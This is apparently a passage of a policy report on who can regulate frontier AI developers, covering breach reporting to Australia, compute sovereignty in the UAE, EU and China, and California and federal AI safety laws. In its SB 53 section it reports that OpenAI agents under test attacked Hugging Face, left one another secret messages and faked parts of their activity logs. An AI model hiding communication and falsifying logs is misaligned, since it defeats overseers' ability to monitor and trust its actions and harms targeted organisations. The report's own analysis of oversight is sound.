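Hosting alone would not have shortened the first 54 days either. A company cannot report a breach it has not found, and even a regulator in the same city would have had to know which of OpenAI's runs to look at. OpenAI says its review covered billions of runs. By October it was using about 7,000 dedicated chips to search roughly 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day. A safety regulator is unlikely to repeat a search like that on its own, wherever it is based.

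Monitoring during the run would have helped more. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the June activity and flagged it for urgent staff review. Kwon told the committee that real-time monitoring had allowed the company to warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. Both claims come from the company, but the state government can check the second.

A home government could require such monitoring by law and send inspectors to check that it works. It could also compel OpenAI to hand over the logs and messages that Australia had to request. These powers would also help in checking companies that report no breaches. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. Australia had no practical way to verify this, but an American regulator with the right powers could demand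 the transcripts.

### A duty to tell foreign victims

OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome a mandatory reporting regime, which the Australian government is considering. Such a regime might have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the time that EU data protection law normally gives a company to notify its regulator of a data breach. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, Australia would then have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If the law had also named a national contact who had to pass the warning on at once, the prime minister's office could have known after about 57 days instead of 92.

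The other 54 days would remain. A duty that begins when a company discovers a breach gives the company a reason not to look for one, so the law would also have to require companies to monitor for breaches and keep logs.

Who receives the report also matters. California's reporting duty sends incident reports to the state, which does not ensure that a victim in Canberra hears about the incident. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents with its agents, and most of them would gain little from a confidential report to an American agency. A duty to notify victims would let them change passwords, fix the security flaw and preserve their own evidence.

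OpenAI was already under pressure over disclosure when it wrote to Australia. Earlier incidents involving its agents and a German wiki had led it to promise its own reporting framework. Three days before the email, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers had criticised the framework for being voluntary. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* notes that the company discussed the wiki incident publicly only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears during training or evaluation.

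Australia could enforce a reporting duty against OpenAI, which has customers and building plans there. If a developer had no business in Australia, the country would have to rely on the developer's home government. That government could require its companies to warn foreign victims and punish those that didn't, but the benefit would go mainly to people abroad. In September, Australia joined more than 20 other countries in calling for common standards and human control of AI. President Trump attacked calls to slow the technology down in his speech at the United Nations.

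## Data centres without developers in the Gulf

OpenAI's building plans near Sydney gave Australia some influence over the company. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building on a much larger scale and plans to host up to 5 gigawatts of data centres, largely for American companies, although no leading frontier developer is based there. Hosting data centres gives a government less power than hosting the developer does; otherwise, the UAE would soon be one of the world's most powerful AI regulators.

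### Why compute attracts regulators

People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but only one company can use a chip at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute easier to regulate: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Only some of these properties help the country where the chips are.

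AI data centres are detectable because they need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and heavy cooling. The host government sees the permit applications and power contracts, and foreigners can also find the buildings. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Abu Dhabi site of Stargate UAE, the first part of the planned complex. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the location was not public and that two people familiar with the matter confirmed it.

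Compute is excludable because whoever has a chip can stop others from using it. This depends most on territory, since the host state's police can enter the data centre and unplug the chips. But customers use the chips over a network, so a company on another continent can also cut off their access if it manages their accounts. It can block one customer without affecting the rest, which is hard to do by unplugging chips.

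Inspectors can also measure compute by counting chips and looking up how fast they are. Counting is easiest on site, but the US government can make a fair estimate from its export licences and Nvidia's sales.

The concentrated supply chain does not help a country that hosts AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. This gives the American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments, above all the American one, power they can use against the host.

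Sastry and colleagues also point out that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it contains. The owner would have to distinguish AI from the other work on the machines, and would have to monitor and report on its customers' work, which raises privacy concerns.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the Emirati government announced the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) says people often confuse the campus with Stargate UAE. The campus is planned to have 5 gigawatts of capacity on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is its first phase.

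G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its data centre company Khazna is putting up the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The owner is therefore closely tied to the state, but under the plan announced in 2025, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, and OpenAI will also use it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are further partners. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the cluster will also have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

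Reuters puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion. In *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, Cabral (2026) gives almost the same figure for all 5 gigawatts, which he calls Stargate. Reuters' version is more plausible, because the chips for a single gigawatt cost tens of billions of dollars.

The campus had no confirmed working capacity by late October 2026, 17 months after it was announced. The UAE's ambassador to the United States said in May that the first advanced chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In August a Khazna executive said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and workers were installing equipment inside, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). He expected to hand them over to customers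 before the end of the year. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) puts this first stage at 500 megawatts, but the other reports all put it at 200. On 27 October The National still expected the 200 megawatts in 2026 but said it was unclear how far the work had progressed. Capacity beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

The war with Iran may change the rest of the plan. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported in September that officials were likely to spread the later phases across several sites and were considering building some underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Underground sites would be harder for foreigners to detect, which would increase the Emirati government's advantage in knowing where the compute is.

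### Chips by licence

American companies need a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that the first licences under the May 2025 agreement covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle, to use in projects in the UAE. G42 did not get permission to buy chips itself until 19 November. It may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

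The department made this approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was still discussing the requirements with G42 when the department announced the approval, and that the bureau said it would monitor compliance. Mackenzie Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the security conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) discusses publishing the conditions as part of a clearer roadmap for Gulf exports.

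More is public about the political terms. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. G42 has promised to build as much in the United States as it does at home, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

The licences cover far fewer chips than the campus could hold. If each chip uses about two kilowatts, including cooling, G42's 35,000 chips would need 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the first stage. Filling all 5 gigawatts would take dozens of approvals of that size, and the chips will need replacing within several years. The UAE therefore has to stay on good terms with Washington long after the first delivery.

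Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, received the same allowance on the same published conditions, but its plans depend even more on future licences. According to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 and HUMAIN Secure US Approval for Advanced Nvidia AI Chips*, it wants 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centres with xAI, which is about 17 times what Commerce approved. Saudi Arabia has also hosted both American and Chinese data centre operators, which the UAE no longer does for AI.

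### Territory, cloud company and chip maker

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines control over compute at three levels: how much AI compute is in a country, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. The study covers nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market.

On the first level, they found AI data centres in 33 countries. Nine of these had only hardware suited to running finished models, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. On the second level, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres that their own cloud companies ran. On the third, most of the chips came from Nvidia, so most of those European countries still depended on an American supplier.

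The UAE clearly passes the first test with Stargate UAE and fails the third. The second is harder to judge because an Emirati company leads the project but American companies are due to operate it. Hawkins and colleagues' own count would not resolve this, since it leaves out smaller providers such as G42.

Who operates a data centre matters because a government can give orders to its own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value. Among projects with a stated AI purpose, the American share of investment value was 56%.

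Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's compute the US government might claim authority over. They take the 54% of large cloud companies' capacity that is in the United States and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. This estimate could be too low, because they could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. If American companies run the same share of those projects as of the rest, the total would be almost 90%. The estimate could also be too high, because China discloses little about its data centres, and few of them are likely to have American operators. The data stop in 2024, before the Gulf agreements.

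A government can claim authority over a data centre without being able to control it. The UAE and the United States could give Oracle opposite orders about the same machine. Oracle's top managers and most of its business are in the United States, so it would probably obey the American order if it could, but Emirati police could still stop it from using the building. European customers of American cloud companies have a similar problem. In June 2025, according to ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute*, Microsoft France told a French Senate hearing under oath that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from the American authorities.

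All three levels concern the machines, but a regulator that wants to understand a model also needs to know where its developer is. Stargate UAE's main user is a developer based in San Francisco.

### What the host could do to a model

If Emirati officials suspected that an OpenAI model running in Abu Dhabi had helped someone attack a local bank, they would have four obvious ways to act against the data centre.

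Gulf governments could send inspectors to count the machines and measure their electricity use. The inspectors might be able to tell training from ordinary use, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step, while customers' requests rise and fall during the day. But they could not learn from the hardware what a model can do or why it helped an attacker.

Cutting the power would be simpler in the UAE than in most countries. State-backed companies plan much of the country's power generation, transmission and demand together, and two of them are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres, The National reports. Once the backup generators ran out of fuel, everything on the site would stop, including services for Emirati agencies and companies that had nothing to do with the attack, and officials would have learned nothing more about the model.

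A Gulf government could seize the hardware. But a careful developer encrypts its weights and keeps the keys elsewhere, so the government might have the chips without being able to read the weights. Even if it could read them, it would have to work out how to run the model without the developer's records. The United States would also be unlikely to approve any more chips.

Demanding records would be more useful. OpenAI or Oracle might have logs that show which customer used the model, when, and how much computing time they bought, which could help the police find the attacker. But if OpenAI trained the model in Texas and only runs it in Abu Dhabi, the training logs and safety tests may never have been in the UAE. Oracle's local technicians could not supply those records even under a court order.

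*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe what the infrastructure is doing, decide what it should do and carry out that decision. The UAE has plenty of legal power over the buildings, but if American companies operate the machines as planned, they will have most of the operational power. The UAE can stop all the work together, but it needs the operator's help to stop a single model and the developer's help to understand that model.

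### Moving the work elsewhere

A developer that runs into trouble with its host can move its work to another site. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. The developer probably already has copies in other data centres, so it may only have to redirect users' requests to them.

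A training run is harder to move. The developer regularly saves the run's progress in a file called a checkpoint, which is several times larger than the finished weights but still takes less than an hour to send at that speed. To resume training, the developer then needs thousands of available chips close together at the new site, with the training data nearby. Finding them could take weeks or months when chips are scarce, so a host has more power over training than over ordinary use.

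A host's leverage over a developer also depends on how much of the developer's compute it hosts. Suppose a developer has 4,000 megawatts of capacity worldwide and uses 3,600. If the host shuts down 200 megawatts, the developer's other sites have enough spare capacity to take over the work. If it shuts down 1,000, the developer has 3,000 left and must drop a sixth of its work. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the UAE would have little leverage over a large developer with the first stage of Stargate and considerably more with the whole gigawatt.

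The Iranian strikes showed that moving work elsewhere is not always easy. Atlas Gridwatch (2026) notes that large cloud companies can reroute work when one region fails, while a national cloud with all its sites in one country is more exposed. Yet Reuters found that services in the region run by Amazon, the largest cloud company, were still disrupted six months after the attacks. Some customers had presumably kept their data or software only there, and local law may require some data to stay in the country. A host therefore has the most control over services for its own people, but interrupting those services would also do it the most harm.

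### Gigafactories in Europe and Chinese chips in China

The EU wants compute that supports its own developers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training advanced models. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips. At two kilowatts a chip, one gigafactory would use about as much electricity as Stargate UAE's first stage. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from companies and other investors.

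| | Stargate UAE | Planned EU gigafactory | Large data centre in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | UAE | EU member state | China |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle, with G42 leading the project | Probably a European consortium | Chinese company |
| Chips | Nvidia | Probably Nvidia or another American designer | Nvidia, Huawei and other Chinese designers |
| Main developers served | American | European | Chinese |

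European buyers don't generally need the licences that G42 needs, but they would still depend on American chips, which President Trump has already threatened to restrict over European digital rules. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act focuses on the operator rather than the chips. It sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, and effectively keeps foreign providers from running the most sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that governments are demanding far more control than good security requires, and that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud.

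A gigafactory would not give the AI Office any new legal power over OpenAI or Anthropic, and running European researchers' work there would not help officials learn about a model in California. If the gigafactory helped a European company reach the frontier, the EU would gain a developer whose offices it could search. Officials could also use the gigafactory to examine open-weight models too large for their own machines.

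China has the territory, the cloud companies and the developers, and is trying to replace the American chips. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Huawei designs the best-known alternative, but its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines because the Dutch government bans their export to China. Sastry and colleagues cite the view that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without these machines, though much less efficiently.

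China also worries that American chips could be tracked or disabled remotely after delivery. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged ways to do this to the company's H20 chip. Nvidia denied that any existed. Replacing American chips with domestic ones would protect Chinese developers from such interference and from American licensing decisions. But it would add little to China's power to regulate those developers, since Beijing was already approving and rejecting chatbots while most ran on Nvidia hardware.

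### Whether compute buys influence

A government that has some compute of its own can threaten to do without a foreign supplier. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries don't need to make everything themselves, but do need enough shared compute to make their rules credible and their dependence reversible. Otherwise the company or government that controls the machines can ignore those rules when it matters most. When Washington took Fable 5 offline, a country with spare chips could have run a weaker open-weight model instead. This works only if the country can use its chips as it likes, which the unpublished conditions on G42's licences may not allow.

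Compute can also help a country train people who understand AI. Cabral cites Jais, an Arabic language model, and K2 Think, a reasoning model from a university in Abu Dhabi, as signs that the UAE can compete. The staff who built these models would know what to ask a foreign developer. But neither team needed a giant data centre at home. G42 and its partners trained the original Jais in 2023 on a supercomputer in California, and the university built the first K2 Think by further training an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. A data centre mainly needs people who understand power, cooling and networks, and that work would not teach them much about how a model behaves.

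The UAE can build power plants and data centres quickly, which developers badly want. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for connections to the American grid, according to The National. In exchange for this capacity, the UAE could ask for benefits such as early access to new models for Emirati testers.

The UAE's bargaining position may weaken once the campus is built. Foreign companies that open a mine or an oil field often lose bargaining power after they have spent their money, because they can't take the site with them. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. In Abu Dhabi the host may be the one that loses power, because an Emirati company is putting up the buildings, which can't be moved, while OpenAI can serve its customers from somewhere else.

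The UAE has also given up its most obvious alternative, which is to spread its purchases among several suppliers. Brookings (2026) recommends doing this as part of "managed interdependence", in which a country also maps what it depends on and makes it easy to switch. In May, however, the Emirati ambassador said of American technology, "We are not hedging." This position probably helped the UAE get chips, but it makes a threat to turn to China less believable.

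For many governments this is a reasonable trade. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that countries behind the frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly than about controlling it. On 2 November 2026 the Emirati state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42. ADNOC expects AI to cut some planning work from months to hours, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). Greater reliance on OpenAI would make a dispute with the company more damaging to the UAE.

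Technology companies also market products to governments as a way to gain AI sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined those sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. According to CIO Dive's summary, it found that OpenAI's offering may give a country better access to frontier models but no more control over the underlying systems.

A host could demand more control as a condition of providing the site. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could report large training runs, and that chips could require approval from several parties before carrying out a risky run. If the host were one of those parties, it could block a single run without cutting the power to everyone. Parts of this technology still need basic research, and the developer, the operator and the US government would all have to accept it. The UAE's best chance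 to ask for this control is probably before it builds the other 4 gigawatts.

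## California and Washington as home regulators

California can question the people who build frontier models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, because all four companies have their headquarters there. The UAE can cut the power to a data centre running those models, but it can't question their developers. The federal government also has jurisdiction over all four companies.

A government that hosts AI developers could gain legal reach over them, technical knowledge of their models and the political will to regulate them. California and Washington have plenty of legal reach, but by December 2026 neither had a law requiring frontier developers to let officials test a model before release.

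### The bill Newsom vetoed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have needed a way to switch these models off. The bill also required a yearly outside audit, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

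California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a related criticism that a fixed compute threshold could come to cover routine development while missing smaller models with worrying abilities.

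These are reasonable objections to a compute threshold, but they can't fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He also did not think regulation should be left to Washington alone, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Opponents had warned that SB 1047 would endanger this position. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who later apologised to Australia's parliament, wrote in August 2024 that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Eight of California's members of Congress also opposed the bill, calling the dangers "hypothetical". After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have put the state's place as the global hub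 of innovation "at tremendous risk".

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage the most serious risks. AGORA's database of AI laws includes the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million the previous year.

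The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

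A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it looks for these risks, what it does about them, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. But the developer writes the framework itself, and SB 53 gives no official the power to reject a weak one.

SB 53 also covers internal deployment, which the EU's AI Act largely leaves out until the model reaches the market. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule.

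Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

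If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

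Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion would be $1.2 billion.

Foreign regulators also benefit from SB 53, because anyone can read the frameworks and model reports. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office contrasts this with the EU, where companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. But incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

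### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A representative of the attorney general told Fortune (2026) that the office was committed to enforcing state law, but the office does not appear to have announced a penalty.

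OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so it could only have qualified as the fourth kind of incident.

The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving their developer. The exception for tests might not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not trying to provoke deception. But officials would also have had to find that the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law sets no method for measuring that.

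Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if, for example, a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. He is probably right that it would have given the state more ways to demand a report, though OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased.

The audits in SB 1047 might have made more of a difference. SB 53 did not give California an auditor of its own to send. OpenAI chose to let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the attack, and it set the terms. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

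The state could still use its older power to investigate. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation by early September, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. Bonta could act without the treaty or help from another government that Australian police would have needed. If the records show that OpenAI broke its own framework on internal use, he can seek penalties under SB 53 even though the company had no duty to report the attack.

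However, a state did not need to host OpenAI to ask questions about the attack. Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states seeking information about it, as Singh reported in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The coalition included Alabama and Utah, which are not centres of frontier AI development.

It is hard to tell how well the confidential parts of SB 53 are working. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

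Two weeks later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it also wanted stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal security. These changes would address the kind of incident OpenAI had just caused but would still leave the monitoring to the developer.

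### Why a host might be lenient

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* how a host can come to favour weak rules. In their simplest model, a government regulates what companies do on its territory. A company can comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad and keep selling in the first country. If the company moves the activity, the government can tolerate this or extend its law to conduct abroad.

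Google Books is one example. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and let Europeans search the results. It avoided European liability for the scanning because the scanning happened outside Europe.

When several governments compete to host a company, the company can share with a lenient host some of what it saves. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and more exports. The Irish government therefore had a reason to keep taxes low and rules light, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with similar incentives.

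As a hypothetical example for AI, suppose a safety rule costs developers $300 million a year and prevents an expected $1 billion of harm worldwide. The host's residents would suffer 5% of that harm, or $50 million. If the rule would make the developers leave, taking $60 million a year in local benefits, the host is $10 million better off without the rule, while the world as a whole is $700 million worse off. A country with no developers would gain from the rule but has less power to impose it.

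The result depends on whether the developers would leave. If they would stay despite the rule, the host would keep the $60 million and avoid $50 million of harm by adopting it.

### California, New York and Illinois

The threat to leave California over SB 1047 was weak. The bill applied to developers doing business in the state wherever they were based, so a company that moved to Texas would have escaped the bill only by giving up its Californian customers. It would also have had to persuade its engineers to move. Lancieri and colleagues' model would therefore predict that most developers would stay and comply.

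Companies are unlikely to carry out a threat to leave the state, but politicians may still worry about it. In 2025 OpenAI needed approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure, because a nonprofit controls the company and he supervises charitable assets in the state. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, though the company denied planning to do so. Bonta used his power over the company to secure safety commitments and a promise that it would remain in California, which he announced when he accepted the restructuring in October.

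The evidence of lobbying is clearer for SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill under pressure from the technology industry. They narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill required reports even of potential serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press. In the last weeks of bargaining, Wiener also agreed to limit which employees the whistleblower rules protect. The limits exclude thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers and board members, according to San Francisco Public Press.

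Two later laws require even less of developers, since neither makes them hire an auditor. SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, sets up government-approved auditors that companies may hire. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that an audit will be relevant to a company's liability if it is sued over harm from its AI, but will not settle the question. Legislators cut back the benefit to companies from an early version of the bill, which would have given certified developers a legal defence against some lawsuits. From 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

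These laws only partly fit the theory of a lenient host. The audits are voluntary and may help companies in court, but the laws also give the state a supply of approved auditors whose work it could later make compulsory.

If hosting developers is the main reason for lenient regulation, New York and Illinois should turn out to be less lenient, because they have fewer frontier laboratories to lose. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations and barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to SB 53 before signing it that December. The signed law drops the release ban and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It still sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for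 reporting incidents, at 72 hours.

In mid-2026, Illinois based its law, SB 315, on those of California and New York (KPMG, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how all three states rely mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's experience suggests that developers can weaken a law without employing many people in the state. Leading the Future, a political group funded partly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, as its first target.

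California then changed its policy, although the developers had not moved. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare stronger rules, and two months later he presented their recommendations. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help. The table compares them with the two earlier measures.

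| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | The developer writes a plan and must take reasonable care | The developer writes a framework and must follow it | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | An audit every year | The developer describes how it uses outside testers | Licensed verifiers test models throughout development and send the state unredacted findings |
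| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down its models | No requirement | The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Recursive self-improvement | No specific limit | No specific limit | The state can cap it |

Under the proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control to order a shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. The recommendations aren't binding unless the legislature enacts them. But they go further than the bill Newsom vetoed, so hosting the industry did not make his earlier caution inevitable. The attacks in 2026 seem to have changed his view of the danger, or at least of what voters would accept.

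California also has to find people who can apply such rules. The nearby AI industry gives the state more experts to recruit but also competes for them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. The careers of its contributors show that experts may be hard to keep in government. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

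### Washington's voluntary arrangements

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant mainly to secure supplies for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The companies and the government's jurisdiction over them had not changed, so only political will can explain the change in policy.

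Trump kept the government's testing body but changed its purpose. The Biden administration had set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on security risks and on helping American industry. CAISI can't force a developer to submit a model, and it can't block a release. Its budget is also much smaller than that of Britain's institute, even though the US hosts most of the leading developers.

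CAISI has some advantages from being in the developers' home country. Anthropic promised government testers early access after the export-control dispute, and the White House reportedly asked that Americans test new models before Britain does. But Trump's executive order of 2 June left cooperation on testing voluntary, so these advantages depend on what the companies expect Washington to do if they refuse.

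The White House accord of 29 September followed the same voluntary approach. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google promised "robust internal controls" in a joint statement of principles. The accord also calls for outside auditors and a responsible committee on each company's board, but it has no legal penalties for companies that ignore it.

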